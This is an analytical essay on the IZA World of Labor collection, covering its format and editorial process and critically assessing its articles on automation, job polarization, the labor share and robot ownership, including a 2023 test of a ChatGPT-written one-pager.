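# IZA World of Labor on technological change, automation and AI

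## What IZA World of Labor is and how its articles are built

IZA World of Labor is a free online collection of more than 500 short, peer-reviewed articles on labor economics, the study of work, wages and unemployment. In each article, an economist who has done research in the area summarizes the evidence on one question, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces poverty or whether gender quotas on company boards work. The articles are written for people outside the field, including ministers and their advisers, members of parliament, union and employer representatives, and journalists. A few cover how robots, computers and artificial intelligence (AI) affect jobs and pay, a subject on which officials usually have to make decisions before the research is settled.

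Every article opens with a one-page summary, and many readers presumably stop there. The collection's usefulness therefore depends a good deal on whether the summary represents the article fairly and whether the article is up to date with the research.

### From Bonn to Luxembourg

IZA, the Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn, launched IZA World of Labor in 2014 with the publisher Bloomsbury. Its first editor-in-chief was Klaus F. Zimmermann, who had founded the institute in 1998 with the Deutsche Post Foundation and Bonn University. The foundation, funded by the postal and logistics company DHL Group (formerly Deutsche Post), supported IZA until 2025. Zimmermann left on March 1, 2016, over a reorganization he said he could not support. Daniel Hamermesh, a labor economist at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced himself as the new editor that year in *Opinions*, the site's commentary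 section. Pierre Cahuc of Sciences Po in Paris had succeeded him by July 2024 and still holds the post.

On February 24, 2025 the foundation announced that it would close the institute at the end of the year. DHL Group had stopped paying, and the foundation wanted to spend its remaining money on climate and sustainability. In *IZA*, a page on his website that reproduces the announcement, Zimmermann blamed "a series of poor business decisions over the last decade", but as a former director he is not a neutral source. In August 2025 the staff told IZA's network of researchers that the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER), a public research institute, would take over the network, its discussion papers and the collection from January 2026. The old company in Bonn is now in liquidation, according to the IZA@LISER Network. The collection is now called World of Labour, with the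 British spelling.

It has also continued to publish, with at least thirteen new or updated articles between March and early November 2026, including a new one on minimum wages and undeclared pay and an updated one on the brain drain. Nine describe a single country's labor market, such as Portugal's or Indonesia's, and none of the thirteen is about AI. LISER has instead published short commentaries on AI, one in October on graduate employment and one in November on vocational workers. The most recent full article on AI dates from 2025.

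### The one-pager

The editors closely prescribe the format of an article. Their *Author guidelines* allow about 27,000 characters, including figures. About 2,400 of these, or some 400 words, are for the summary at the front, called the "one-pager". The summary takes roughly two minutes to read, and the whole article takes about twenty.

Each article opens with a title, a one-line teaser and an elevator pitch, which explains in three to five sentences why the question matters. The author may not give an opinion or cite anything in the pitch. A single chart appears next to it. The pros and cons follow in two columns of at most five bullet points each. This format suits a title that names a policy, such as gender quotas, since one can be for or against a quota. It suits a question about technology less well, because computers are not a policy that one can be for or against. The editors let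 authors use the columns for "new insights" and "limitations" instead, and in articles on a single country the headings become "strengths" and "weaknesses". In every version, the bullet points don't show how many studies support them.

The page ends with the author's main message, two or three sentences that the editors call a "personal, subjective recommendation". The author should say whether the pros or the cons prevail and link the answer to a policy. The editors ask authors to avoid sentences like "more research is needed".

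Two worked examples in the guidelines show what this does to a message. In the first, an author writing about trade policy and employment warns that "no generalization is feasible" and that seeking one is "pretty much a fool's errand". The improved version drops the warning and ends with the statement that interfering with trade to increase employment "is counter-productive and harms the economy", though it keeps a remark that distortions in labor markets vary from country to country. In the second, "There is growing evidence that obese people often receive lower wages" becomes "Obese people often receive lower wages", and a new last sentence recommends taxes on sugared drinks as a possible tool. An official can do more with the new versions, but the editors made them more useful by cutting an admission of uncertainty, and someone who reads only the page cannot tell that it was cut.

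An official with five minutes gets a topic, a list of considerations and a named expert's recommendation, and has to take them on trust. World of Labor's *The labour market in Portugal, 2000-2024*, which Anabela Carneiro of the University of Porto wrote in April 2026, is typical in form. The page lists five strengths and five weaknesses and gives a message, but it has no reference numbers.

### The full article

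The second part covers the same ground with the evidence. It starts with a "motivation", often a surprising figure or an apparent paradox, and then discusses the pros and cons under headings the author chooses, with a few charts or tables and, where necessary, a box that explains a term. Authors cite their main studies by number in square brackets and do not name the researchers in the text. This keeps the prose light, but readers cannot tell from a sentence whether the study it cites is the author's own. It may often be, since the editors welcome authors who draw on their own research, provided they acknowledge it.

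The numbered studies are an article's key references, and there are normally ten to thirteen of them. The article also has a short list of further reading for general readers and a longer list of additional references for specialists, which the text does not cite.

A section on limitations and gaps follows the discussion. It is probably the most valuable part for a reader with an hour, because the author has to set out data problems, untested theories and unanswered questions, and flag any evidence with a high risk of bias. The guidelines don't require any of this to appear in the one-pager, and they set no minimum length for the section. In Carneiro's article it is one sentence, a caution about breaks in the statistical series.

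The argument ends with the summary and policy advice, which can be more candid than the front page. Carneiro's main message calls for policies to attract and retain the professionals that the Portuguese economy needs. Her closing section describes policies Portugal has adopted, such as income tax exemptions for people up to 35, and adds that future research must assess whether they keep young people in the country. That caveat is fairly important for a finance ministry elsewhere that is considering similar policies.

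Online, each article also has an evidence map, a world map with a pin on every country for which the reference lists contain empirical studies. The editorial office compiles it and the author approves it. An official in Vietnam, for example, can see whether anyone has studied the question there or whether the article rests on American and German data. Each pin gives the number of studies and opens the list of references, but it doesn't show whether the studies agree. According to IZA World of Labor's *Frequently asked questions*, the site also records the type of data and the method for every key reference, so a reader can distinguish a field experiment from a simple correlation without opening the paper. In an hour, a reader can read the whole article, look up their own country, and check the one or two studies that the recommendation relies on most.

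One or two anonymous referees review each article. They know who the author is, but the author does not know who they are ("single-blind" review). In World of Labor's *Reviewer guidelines*, the editors ask referees to look for bias, missing studies and misquoted research. They also remind them that authors write by invitation and that "wherever possible, we wish to accept not reject the paper". This kind of review can improve an article, but it is a weaker filter than review at a journal that rejects most submissions. A development editor, who need not be an academic economist, then fits the text to the format, sometimes rewriting it extensively. Some errors remain. In her discussion, Carneiro writes that Portuguese unemployment peaked at 18.5% in early 2013, but in her summary she gives the peak as 18.1% in the same quarter.

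Articles have version numbers. If new research would substantially change an article's conclusions, the editorial board commissions a new version, and the old one stays available. In RePEc, a database of economics papers, Nick Drydakis's *Artificial intelligence and labor market outcomes* is listed as a new article from 2025, with the number 514. *Innovation and employment in the era of artificial intelligence*, by Marco Vivarelli and Guillermo Arenas Díaz, is also from 2025, but its number is 154.2 because it is the second version of a much older article. If the board thinks that new evidence doesn't substantially change the conclusions, it only adds the studies to the additional references. A recent title in that list therefore doesn't mean that anybody has revised the text. Because AI changes quickly, the version's date is the first thing to check.

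### A one-pager by ChatGPT

In April 2023 Lucy Moore, who managed the collection's production at Bloomsbury, tested whether OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT could write for it. Her first prompt asked only for an article, in the collection's style, about ChatGPT's effect on the labor market. The chatbot returned unstructured paragraphs. She then asked it to structure the response as an IZA World of Labor article, with an elevator pitch and pros and cons. Hamermesh printed the result in full in an opinion piece for IZA World of Labor (2023).

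The second attempt follows the right format, with a title, a pitch, three pros (higher productivity, new jobs for people who run such systems, possibly higher wages), three cons (lost jobs, a shift in the skills that employers want, uneven access) and a conclusion. Hamermesh found the style and grammar correct but said he would still have rejected it. It had "no specific conclusions", he wrote, only talk about general impacts, and "the term rubbish comes to mind". His criticism seems fair, since the page contains no study, country or number. One of the cons includes chatbots among the jobs that ChatGPT might replace. The conclusion begins by repeating the pitch almost word for word, then advises policymakers to consider the impacts carefully, but doesn't indicate whether the pros outweigh the cons.

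This is quite an informative test of the format. The template ensures that a page has a topic, two columns and a tolerable length, but a writer, human or not, can meet all of those requirements while knowing nothing about the subject. The rest of what makes a one-pager good must come from the author's knowledge of the research and from referees and editors who ask what evidence supports each line.

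It is worth much less as a test of AI. Moore asked for one page on one subject and didn't ask for evidence, and Hamermesh knew where the page came from when he judged it. He concluded that ChatGPT "does not substitute for creative thought, at least not in economics", which is more than one bad page can support. At most, his conclusion applies to a model from April 2023, not to later ones.

### Readers, and what briefs do to them

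In IZA World of Labor (2024), Cahuc marked the collection's tenth anniversary with a list of its most popular articles. *How is new technology changing job design?*, by Michael Gibbs and (in its 2022 version) Sergei Bazylik, came seventh, with 9,960 views in twelve months. The most viewed article, on entrepreneurs, had 30,438. These are respectable numbers for labor economics, but a view records only that somebody opened a page. Cahuc counts students and researchers among the readers, and most of the 9,960 views could have come from undergraduates writing essays. The figures also don't show whether anyone read beyond the one-pager or decided anything differently afterwards.

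Better evidence has to come from experiments, and the closest one tested a different product, the policy brief, which is a short non-technical summary of research for decision-makers. In *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) ran a randomized trial of one such brief. They emailed more than 75,000 people on the mailing lists of development organizations, and 807 agreed to take part. The five-page brief summarized a systematic review of whether farming programs improve children's nutrition. The review's main conclusion was that the evidence was thin.

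The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received only the brief. The second and third received the brief and the same opinion piece, attributed to a research fellow in one group and to the director of a development organization in the other. The fourth received a placebo, a brief on an unrelated subject. Before and after reading, all participants rated how well certain programs work and how strong the evidence for them is, or answered "I don't know." The researchers then compared the change in each of the first three groups with the change in the placebo group to account for changes that would have happened anyway.

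The brief made people more likely to have an opinion about the strength of the evidence. It changed what those opinions were only on biofortification (breeding crops with more nutrients), where readers became slightly more skeptical. Nearly all of that change came from people who had no opinion beforehand; those with strong prior beliefs hardly changed their minds. The opinion piece and its byline affected what people reported doing afterwards, such as passing the brief on, but not what they believed.

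*Do policy briefs change beliefs?*, a World Bank commentary on the trial, reports that biofortification was the only program singled out in the policy implications on the brief's first page. This bears directly on the one-pager because it fits the idea that readers absorb what comes first. The trial did not vary the first page, however, so this reading is only plausible.

These results warrant caution. About one in a hundred of the people invited took part, and half of those had dropped out by the first follow-up survey and some 70% by the last, three months on. The only evidence of what participants did with the brief is their own reports. *Exploring the impact of research communications*, from the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), also acknowledges that people rarely consult a brief in isolation. IDS was one of three organizations behind the trial, and another, the International Initiative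 for Impact Evaluation, funded it. Surveys of whether policymakers value briefs are inconclusive too. In one, 79% called them valuable, though critics objected to leading questions. In another, of about 500 people in and around government, briefs ranked near the bottom, below meetings and advice from individual experts.

If the trial's findings are roughly right, an IZA World of Labor article will have the most effect on officials who have no prior view on its subject. These are the readers the editors want to reach, but they are also the least able to notice when a one-page summary makes stronger claims than the full article.

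### Five terms

Five concepts recur in the articles on technology. A *task* is a single activity within a job. A receptionist books appointments, answers the phone and calms angry visitors, and a computer may take over the booking while the receptionist still calms the visitors. *Skill-biased technological change* raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, as when an engineering office buys design software, hires another engineer and no longer needs anyone to copy drawings. *Routine-biased technological change* replaces workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, whatever the workers' skill level. Payroll software does the work of a trained bookkeeper, but the office still needs its cleaner, who may have far less schooling. The economist Meltem Ucal, in CORDIS's *Reshaping Europe's workforce in light of AI*, gives data entry, scheduling and standardized reporting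 as further examples of routine work. *Job polarization* is a fall in the share of middle-skill, middle-wage jobs relative to jobs at the top and the bottom, as when a town's bank lays off clerks while its hospital hires both surgeons and porters. The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits rather than to the owners of capital. It can also be calculated for a single business. If a bakery has 100 euros left after paying for flour and electricity, and the staff receive 60 of them, the labor share is 60%. If a new oven then reduces the hours of work needed and the wage bill drops to 50 euros, the share falls to 50%, even though nobody's hourly pay has gone down.

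## Richard Freeman on who owns the robots

Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard University, wrote one of the collection's first articles, *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2014). The current version is his May 2015 revision. By robots he means any machinery, from computers to AI programs, that substitutes well for human work. He argues that the effect of these machines on people's well-being depends mainly on who owns them. He cites an estimate that 47% of US jobs are at risk of computerization, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he doesn't expect people to run out of work.

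### Work for everyone, at some wage

Freeman's reason is comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should specialize where its advantage is largest or its disadvantage smallest. In *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World*, a 2016 essay for Harvard Magazine, he imagines a robot that is twice as efficient as a human at driving and 50% more efficient at picking blueberries. Suppose the human can make one delivery or fill one crate an hour. If the robot drives and the human picks, together they make two deliveries and fill one crate. If they swap, they make one delivery and fill one and a half crates. As long as a delivery and a crate are worth about the same, the first arrangement is better, and the human has a job despite being worse at both tasks.

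The principle doesn't determine what the job pays. No grower will pay the picker more per crate than a robot would cost, so the most the picker can earn per crate falls as robots get cheaper. In the 2015 version, Freeman added a paragraph on this "iron law": the better a machine can substitute for a skill, the more it pushes down the wages of people doing competing tasks. So everybody could have work while people who live on their wages get poorer.

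Freeman fairly presents economists' answer to this worry. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, showed that labor gains from new technology in a well-functioning market economy as long as the supply of labor is less elastic than the supply of capital. This holds whether the technology saves labor or capital. The supply of something is elastic if a slightly higher price brings much more of it. The supply of machines is elastic because investors build more whenever machines earn more than the usual return, but higher wages don't produce many more people.

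In a hypothetical example, a workshop produces goods worth $100 an hour. The workers receive $60 and the owners of the machines receive $40, just enough to attract investors. New technology then raises output to $120. If the owners try to keep the extra $20, other investors will supply machines for $40, and firms will bid for the workers, who are the scarce input, until they receive $80. In general, the hourly wage is w = (Y − rK)/L, where Y is output, K the number of machines, r the return on each and L the hours of labor. If competition among investors holds r constant and output rises with the same inputs, w has to rise.

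Freeman thinks history fits Simon's model. The real return on capital has been roughly constant in the long run, while real wages have trended upward. But he objects that Simon treated all workers as alike and ignored who owns the machines. These are real omissions, but they don't refute Simon's result. If wages rise as he predicted, workers on average do well even without owning shares.

Freeman makes a more damaging objection in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (2018). A machine that substitutes perfectly for a person adds to the supply of labor just as another worker would. Investors can then build more labor whenever doing so is profitable, so Simon's condition fails and wages fall. Whether this happens depends on how close to perfect the substitutes become. Simon's model suited the 1960s, when machines mostly took over physically hard assembly-line jobs, but Freeman doubts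 it suits machines that also do "brain work".

### The trouble with skill as an explanation

Most labor economists drop Simon's assumption that workers are identical and divide them by skill, which leads to the theory of skill-biased technological change. Freeman accepts that this theory explains some of the main facts. Over about 40 years, the pay gap between more and less skilled workers widened even though far more people became skilled, so demand for skilled workers must have grown faster than supply.

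But in almost all studies, Freeman writes, technology is "an unmeasured factor operating behind the scenes." Researchers see a change in pay that supply can't account for and attribute it to the bias of technology. Because the model is built to fit the facts, its fit is little evidence that the explanation is right. He also points out that advanced countries have access to the same technologies and have all educated more people, yet inequality is higher in the United States than in many European countries, where unions and welfare states are stronger.

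The measurement objection seems to me logically stronger than the comparison of countries, which is easier to overrate. The comparison shows that technology can't explain why some countries are more unequal than others, but the same technology could still have raised inequality in every country, from different starting points.

### A replacement robot, with numbers

Freeman asks readers to imagine a robot that can take over their job and earn what they earn. If they own it, they keep the income and gain free time. If somebody else owns it, they have to look for new work at lower pay. He gives no figures. As an illustration, a worker earning $50,000 might lose the job to a robot that earns $50,000 after running costs, and find another job at $30,000.

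| Worker's stake in the robot | New wage | Income from the robot | Worker's total income | Income of other owners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 40% | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 100% | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

Total income is $80,000 in every row, so the robot makes society richer whoever owns it. The worker breaks even by owning 40% of the robot because the lost wages ($20,000) are 40% of the income it generates. If the new job paid only $20,000, the worker would need to own 60%.

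Getting the stake is the difficult part. At a return of 5% a year, an income of $20,000 requires $400,000 of capital, or eight years of the old salary. According to survey figures in Freeman's 2018 paper, American employees who own stock in their company hold a median of $10,000, which would yield $500 a year at the same return.

### Is labor's share falling?

Freeman cites the fall in the labor share as evidence that income is already moving toward owners. Between 1990 and 2009 the share fell in 26 of 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 26 include the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and France. He warns that the size of the fall depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed and the public sector, and that two US agencies disagree about it.

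These figures support the claim about capital much better than the claim about robots. Freeman connects the two by treating robots as "capital equipment that embodies modern technology", but he has no separate measure of that technology's effects. He finds the same weakness in the skill-biased technological change explanation.

*Understanding the global decline in the labor income share* (Saumik Paul, 2020), another article in the collection, divides the labor share by skill. Paul reports that the share going to skilled workers in the United States has risen since the early 1980s, so the overall decline comes entirely from the falling share of unskilled workers. Worldwide, the share has also risen for high-skilled workers and fallen for middle- and low-skilled ones. Part of that rise must come from growth in the number of high-skilled workers, but Paul attributes it mainly to higher pay for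 skill.

His explanation depends on how strongly firms respond when machines become cheaper. Suppose the cost of machines falls by 10% relative to wages. The owners' share of income rises if firms then use 15% more machines per worker, but falls if they use only 5% more. Most studies find the weaker response, which should have raised labor's share. Paul resolves this puzzle by arguing that machines replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more useful, and that the unskilled workers' losses can outweigh the skilled workers' gains.

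Paul therefore recommends better skills and job creation for low-skilled workers, and doesn't mention ownership. Freeman would probably reply that robots are taking on increasingly skilled work, so a degree protects people only for a while. In his closing section, Paul also calls for redistribution in the medium to long term, but he leaves this out of his main message. He also leaves out a caveat from his limitations section that the US labor share no longer declines after adjustments for depreciation and production taxes.

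Recent figures are mixed. Labor's share of world GDP fell from 53.0% in 2015 to 52.6% in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the series is a modelled estimate by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and includes the self-employed. The share dropped most steeply in 2023, when inflation had outrun wages, and has gradually recovered since. In high-income countries, the closest match to Freeman's group, it fell from 58.7% in 2004 to 55.4% in 2024, according to IDEAs, a network of development economists. The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026* points to some recovery there too, since labor costs per unit of output rose faster than profits per unit in most member countries between early 2025 and early 2026.

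The United States looks much more like Freeman's forecast. In *Labor share at its lowest level* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that it was 66.2% in late 1960, but it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the fall therefore happened before Freeman wrote and long before generative AI. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower figure, but it uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, so the two figures don't show a three-point drop in one quarter.

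Freeman's remedy holds up better here than his diagnosis, because people who own capital gain if capital's share of income rises, whether the cause is robots, trade or weak unions.

### Employee ownership and its limits

Freeman lists several ways for workers to acquire capital. A trust can hold shares in their firm on their behalf, or the firm can sell them shares at a discount, grant them stock options or pay them part of its profits. Pension funds and mutual funds can invest workers' savings in other companies. He prefers ownership in the worker's own firm because it also gives workers a reason to "work harder and smarter". Governments can encourage employee ownership with tax breaks, as the United States has done since 1974 for Employee Stock Ownership Plans (ESOPs), or by favoring employee-owned firms in public contracts.

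He agrees that unions and welfare states used to do this job, but argues that unions have become nearly irrelevant in the US private sector and that tight budgets and aging populations limit what governments can redistribute. This argument is a political forecast from the years after the financial crisis, and he offers no evidence that unions or redistribution work less well than shares. Tax breaks for employee ownership also need political support, but they may win it more easily, at least in the United States. Polls in his 2018 paper show net support for such legislation among both Democrats and Republicans there, while a small majority opposed a universal basic income.

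The evidence that employee ownership improves firms is positive but thin. In the article, Freeman cites one book for it, which he wrote with Joseph Blasi and Douglas Kruse. In 2018 he added a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.04 between ownership and performance. Squaring that figure shows that ownership accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance between firms. He also concedes that firms that chose employee ownership early probably benefited more than firms that adopt it for a tax break would.

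A worker who holds shares in an employer risks losing wages and savings at the same time. Blasi, Kruse and Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, estimated that workers should keep no more than 10–15% of their assets in their own firm. Under a 15% limit, the worker who needs $400,000 in robot shares would need almost $2.7 million in total assets. Freeman suspects the limit is too cautious, because ESOP firms go bankrupt less often. In US surveys, 2.3% of workers with employee ownership had been laid off, against 9.9% of workers in firms without it, though the firms with employee ownership may well have been more stable to begin with.

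Many people also work for an employer that owns no robots or has no shares to give. This problem arises in Freeman's own example, in which a university replaces a calculus lecturer with a video course. He notes that the lecturer gains only by holding rights over the technology or shares in the firm that made the video. Profit sharing at the university would do little for the dismissed lecturer.

By 2018 Freeman had largely accepted that employee ownership isn't enough. He estimates that spreading it and profit sharing more widely might add about 5% to median income, which would not make up for stagnant or falling wages. He gives more weight to pension and mutual funds, which were already in the 2014 article, and adds sovereign wealth funds, through which a state invests public money. These funds spread risk and can reach people regardless of what their employer owns.

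Pension funds and public wealth funds also have limits. Pension funds pay out only in retirement, and their share of US equity leveled off at a little over 35%, although the management writer Peter Drucker had predicted in 1976 that workers would own at least half by 1985. Alaska's oil fund pays every resident a yearly dividend, which ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008, and a study of it found no effect on total employment. Norway's fund was worth $193,000 per person in 2017. A 5% return on that would be $9,650 a year, about half of what the worker in the illustration lost, though Norway uses the money mainly for government spending. A country without oil would have to pay for a dividend from other public revenue, probably taxes, which would make it close to the government redistribution that Freeman had told workers not to rely on.

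### What reaches the one-pager

Freeman last revised the article in 2015, and the current version includes neither the 5% estimate nor the sovereign funds. It also never mentions the danger of tying wages and savings to one firm, even under limitations. The main message, which is the same in both versions, recommends company shares, stock options and pay linked to profits, and warns that workers without a stake "will become serfs". It leaves out unions, as well as pension and mutual funds, which are the article's only options for spreading risk. IZA's announcement of the revised article (2015) lists five recommendations and also mentions neither kind of fund.

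The bullet points are more misleading than the message. Skill-biased technological change is listed among the pros, with no mention that Freeman spends much of a section doubting it. The first pro is that policy can eliminate joblessness caused by technology, and the first con is that robots are replacing labor. But Freeman writes in his closing section that the problem "is not workers losing jobs to machines". Someone who reads only the first page could easily mistake the article for a warning about unemployment.

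## Sergei Bazylik and Michael Gibbs on job design and the loss of middle-skill jobs

Michael Gibbs, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks machines usually take over only part of a job, whereas Freeman imagines a robot that takes over all of it. In Gibbs's view, what happens to the worker depends on the part that remains. Gibbs wrote the first version of *How is new technology changing job design?* alone in March 2017. His Chicago colleague Sergei Bazylik joined him for the current version, which dates from August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

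### A job as a bundle of tasks

Bazylik and Gibbs (2022) describe a job as a bundle of manual, cognitive and social tasks, and firms decide which of these to automate. A machine does a task the same way every time, without personal conflicts or sick days, and its cost per unit often falls sharply as output grows. But someone first has to study the task and break it into steps, which costs money. That investment pays best when the task is easy to specify and will stay the same for years, so firms automate predictable work first, in offices as well as factories.

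Bazylik and Gibbs use the travel agent as their example of replacement. Booking a flight means searching well-structured information and then following steps that hardly change. Websites now do both, and the occupation has almost disappeared. Nurses have kept their jobs, but their tasks have changed. Bedside machines monitor patients and dispense medicine, while contact with the patient is, in the authors' view, largely impossible to automate. Algorithms assist radiologists by examining far more scans than a person could and picking out the unusual ones, so doctors have more time to interpret those and to plan treatment with individual patients.

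Technology also adds tasks, and sometimes whole occupations. The chart on the one-pager shows that US employment grew between 1940 and 2018 in every group of occupations except farming and mining, and that most of the new employment was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940. This is good evidence against the idea that machines use up a fixed stock of work, but it doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got any of the new ones.

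Bazylik and Gibbs also expect automation to change how interesting jobs are. When machines do most of a process, workers keep only a few repetitive tasks that are still too expensive to automate, and managers make the decisions. When technology assists workers instead, firms tend to let them solve problems and try out ideas.

### Why the middle shrinks

Bookkeepers and data-entry clerks mostly process information according to rules, so computers can do much of their work. High-skill jobs involve more analysis, invention and leadership, which computers have tended to assist. Many low-skill jobs require dexterity or contact with customers, which machines have handled poorly. The result is job polarization, in which middle-skill jobs decline relative to high- and low-skill ones. Researchers often use pay as a proxy for skill, so a "middle-skill" job is usually a middle-wage one.

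This pattern fits routine-biased technological change. Under skill-biased change, the least skilled workers would have lost the most. The routine-biased theory is also easier to test, because researchers can classify an occupation's tasks as routine before looking at how its employment changed. This partly answers Freeman's complaint about unmeasured technology.

Bazylik and Gibbs chart OECD data on how the employment shares of low-, middle- and high-skill occupations changed in 23 countries between 1995 and 2015. They say the chart illustrates both the loss of middle-skill jobs and the rise in wage inequality. The claim about middle-skill jobs is fairly secure, since Siu and Jaimovich (2019) also describe a pronounced drop over four decades in the fraction of people working in middle-wage jobs in the United States and other industrialized economies. The claim about wage inequality is shakier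 because the chart contains no wage data.

### Salvatori's test

Andrea Salvatori, then at the University of Essex, questioned the wage claim two years before Gibbs's first version. His short piece appeared in The Conversation on May 26, 2015, according to his research institute (ISER 2015). IZA World of Labor lists it among its opinions.

Salvatori (2015), in *Why we can't blame the loss of mid-level jobs purely on robots*, reasons that if technology reduces the demand for middle-skill workers, both their numbers and their pay should fall relative to those of workers in higher- and lower-skill jobs. Both happened in the United States in the 1990s but not in the 2000s. In Germany and the United Kingdom, jobs polarized but wages generally did not.

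In Britain, the share of employees in middle-skill occupations fell by 19 percentage points between 1979 and 2012, while the share in high-skill occupations rose by 16 points and the share in low-skill ones by three. Salvatori attributes much of this shift to the growth in graduates. Their share of employees has tripled since the early 1990s, which accounts for all the growth in high-skill occupations and a third of the decline in middle-skill ones. Technology may still have played a part, since more people may have gone to university because employers wanted graduates. Wage growth is also consistent with his explanation. In the 2000s, wages grew 10% less in the best-paid tenth of occupations than in median ones, as one would expect if the supply of graduates was growing faster than demand.

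Clerks are the most awkward case for Bazylik and Gibbs, who write in their elevator pitch that there are "fewer and lower-paid jobs for middle-skill workers". British clerical jobs did become fewer, but clerks' pay grew about as fast as that of professionals such as doctors and lawyers, whose real wages rose by about 64%. Salvatori borrows an explanation from David Autor, an MIT economist and early proponent of the idea that computers displace mid-skilled workers. Computers took over much of the filing, and the remaining secretaries do organizational work that once belonged to managers. Average pay may also have risen because the worst-paid clerks left first. Either way, an occupation can shrink without becoming worse paid or duller, which the task account explains quite well but the one-pager doesn't allow for.

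Other researchers doubt that computers are the main cause even of the job losses. IZA's *Posts tagged with Andrea Salvatori* include a 2016 item on research by Guido Matias Cortes and Salvatori, whose headline gives the outsourcing of cognitive tasks, not technology, as the cause. Autor, quoted in The Week's *Is the internet killing middle class jobs?*, suspects that the dot-com bust, the financial crisis and Chinese imports did more to slow the US labor market after 2000. James Bessen goes furthest, finding in *How computer automation affects occupations* that US occupations that use computers have grown faster since 1980, even highly routine and mid-wage ones, although these occupations substitute for others. Bazylik and Gibbs discuss trade and offshoring only under limitations, and in their main message technology alone "causes polarization".

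### An exception in Central and Eastern Europe

The collection published a counterexample a month after Gibbs's first version, Piotr Lewandowski's *The changing nature of jobs in Central and Eastern Europe* (2017). Lewandowski, who heads the Institute for Structural Research in Poland, finds no job polarization in ten formerly communist countries that joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013.

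He sorts tasks by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive. Assembling parts is routine manual work, and driving is non-routine manual work. A bank teller does mostly routine cognitive work, and an engineer does mostly non-routine cognitive work. In the United States and Western Europe, both kinds of routine work have declined since the 1980s. In Central and Eastern Europe, manual work declined, but routine cognitive work grew between the late 1990s and the early 2010s in all of the ten countries except Hungary and Slovenia.

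Lewandowski gives two reasons why the East kept its middle-skill jobs. First, Western Europe lost such jobs partly because its factories closed, but in the East most of the change came from people leaving farms, and the growing service sector needed clerks and salespeople. Second, education expanded. The share of workers with a degree rose from 17% in 1998 to 28% in 2013, and one study he cites attributes over 80% of the growth in non-routine cognitive work to graduates. Demand for routine office work therefore rose along with the supply of graduates.

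He doesn't think this means the region has escaped automation, because by the early 2010s 33% of its workers had highly routine jobs, which computers could still take over. Lewandowski (2024) later pointed out that economists also expect globalization to move routine-intensive tasks from high-wage to low-wage countries. If that is right, some of the middle-skill jobs that Western Europe lost moved east instead of being automated.

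Most of these studies have a weakness in their data. They take the content of each occupation from O*NET, a US database, so they assume that a clerk in Bucharest does the same work as a clerk in Boston. Lewandowski acknowledges this under limitations and adds that surveys of European workers give similar results. He recommends more education and computer skills, but this advice fits poorly with his finding, included on his one-pager, that graduates' jobs also became more routine.

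Lewandowski's sample and Bazylik and Gibbs's chart both include the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. An official in Prague who read only the more popular article would prepare for a problem that, according to the other article, the Czech Republic had so far avoided.

### Half of all jobs, or one in ten?

Bazylik and Gibbs report that a study of 7,000 jobs found nearly half of them at high risk of automation in the next ten to 20 years. According to IZA World of Labor's *References for How is new technology changing job design?*, the study is *The Future of Employment* by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, the source of the 47% that Freeman cites. Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations, so the article's figure is about ten times too high. Two referees and the editors missed the error, but it doesn't affect the argument. The dates are more likely to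 mislead, because the estimate comes from a 2013 working paper and so refers to 2023 to 2033. Someone reading "the next ten to 20 years" in an article from 2022 would place that period about a decade later.

Bazylik and Gibbs report that other researchers put the share at 5–10%. The estimates differ mainly because the researchers count differently, not because they disagree much about what machines can do. Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single probability of automation, so everybody in a high-risk occupation counted as being at high risk. Their critics looked at the tasks that make up a job.

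Suppose a country has 100 bookkeepers, 90 of whom also advise clients, and software can enter and check figures but can't advise clients. An estimate by occupation may put all 100 at high risk, while an estimate by task puts only the other ten at high risk.

The lower figure is the better estimate of how many jobs could disappear entirely, but it is a poor guide to how many people an employer will need. If software takes over 60% of the work of each of ten bookkeepers, none of their jobs is fully automatable, but four people could do the remaining work. Whether the other six lose their jobs depends on how many more clients cheaper bookkeeping brings in. Neither estimate accounts for this, and both concern what is technically possible, not what firms will find profitable.

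Bazylik and Gibbs don't cite a source for the 5–10% figure. The source is probably a 2016 OECD paper by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, which appears only among the additional references. In 2019 IZA summarized the three economists' view as more polarization but no mass unemployment.

The one-pager leaves out this dispute. Gibbs's 2017 version opened with a chart of the share of workers at high risk of automation. The 2022 version replaces it with the chart of new job titles, and in its main message "some" expect computers to replace many workers while "others" are skeptical. The new page is calmer in tone, but an official can't tell from it that the two camps are partly answering different questions.

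### The safe tasks, four years on

The full article has a table of the tasks that are hardest to automate, with examples that include research, law, teaching, nursing, surgery and waiting tables. Bazylik and Gibbs describe the radiologist's remaining work, interpreting anomalous images and planning treatment, as "safely out of the reach of automation".

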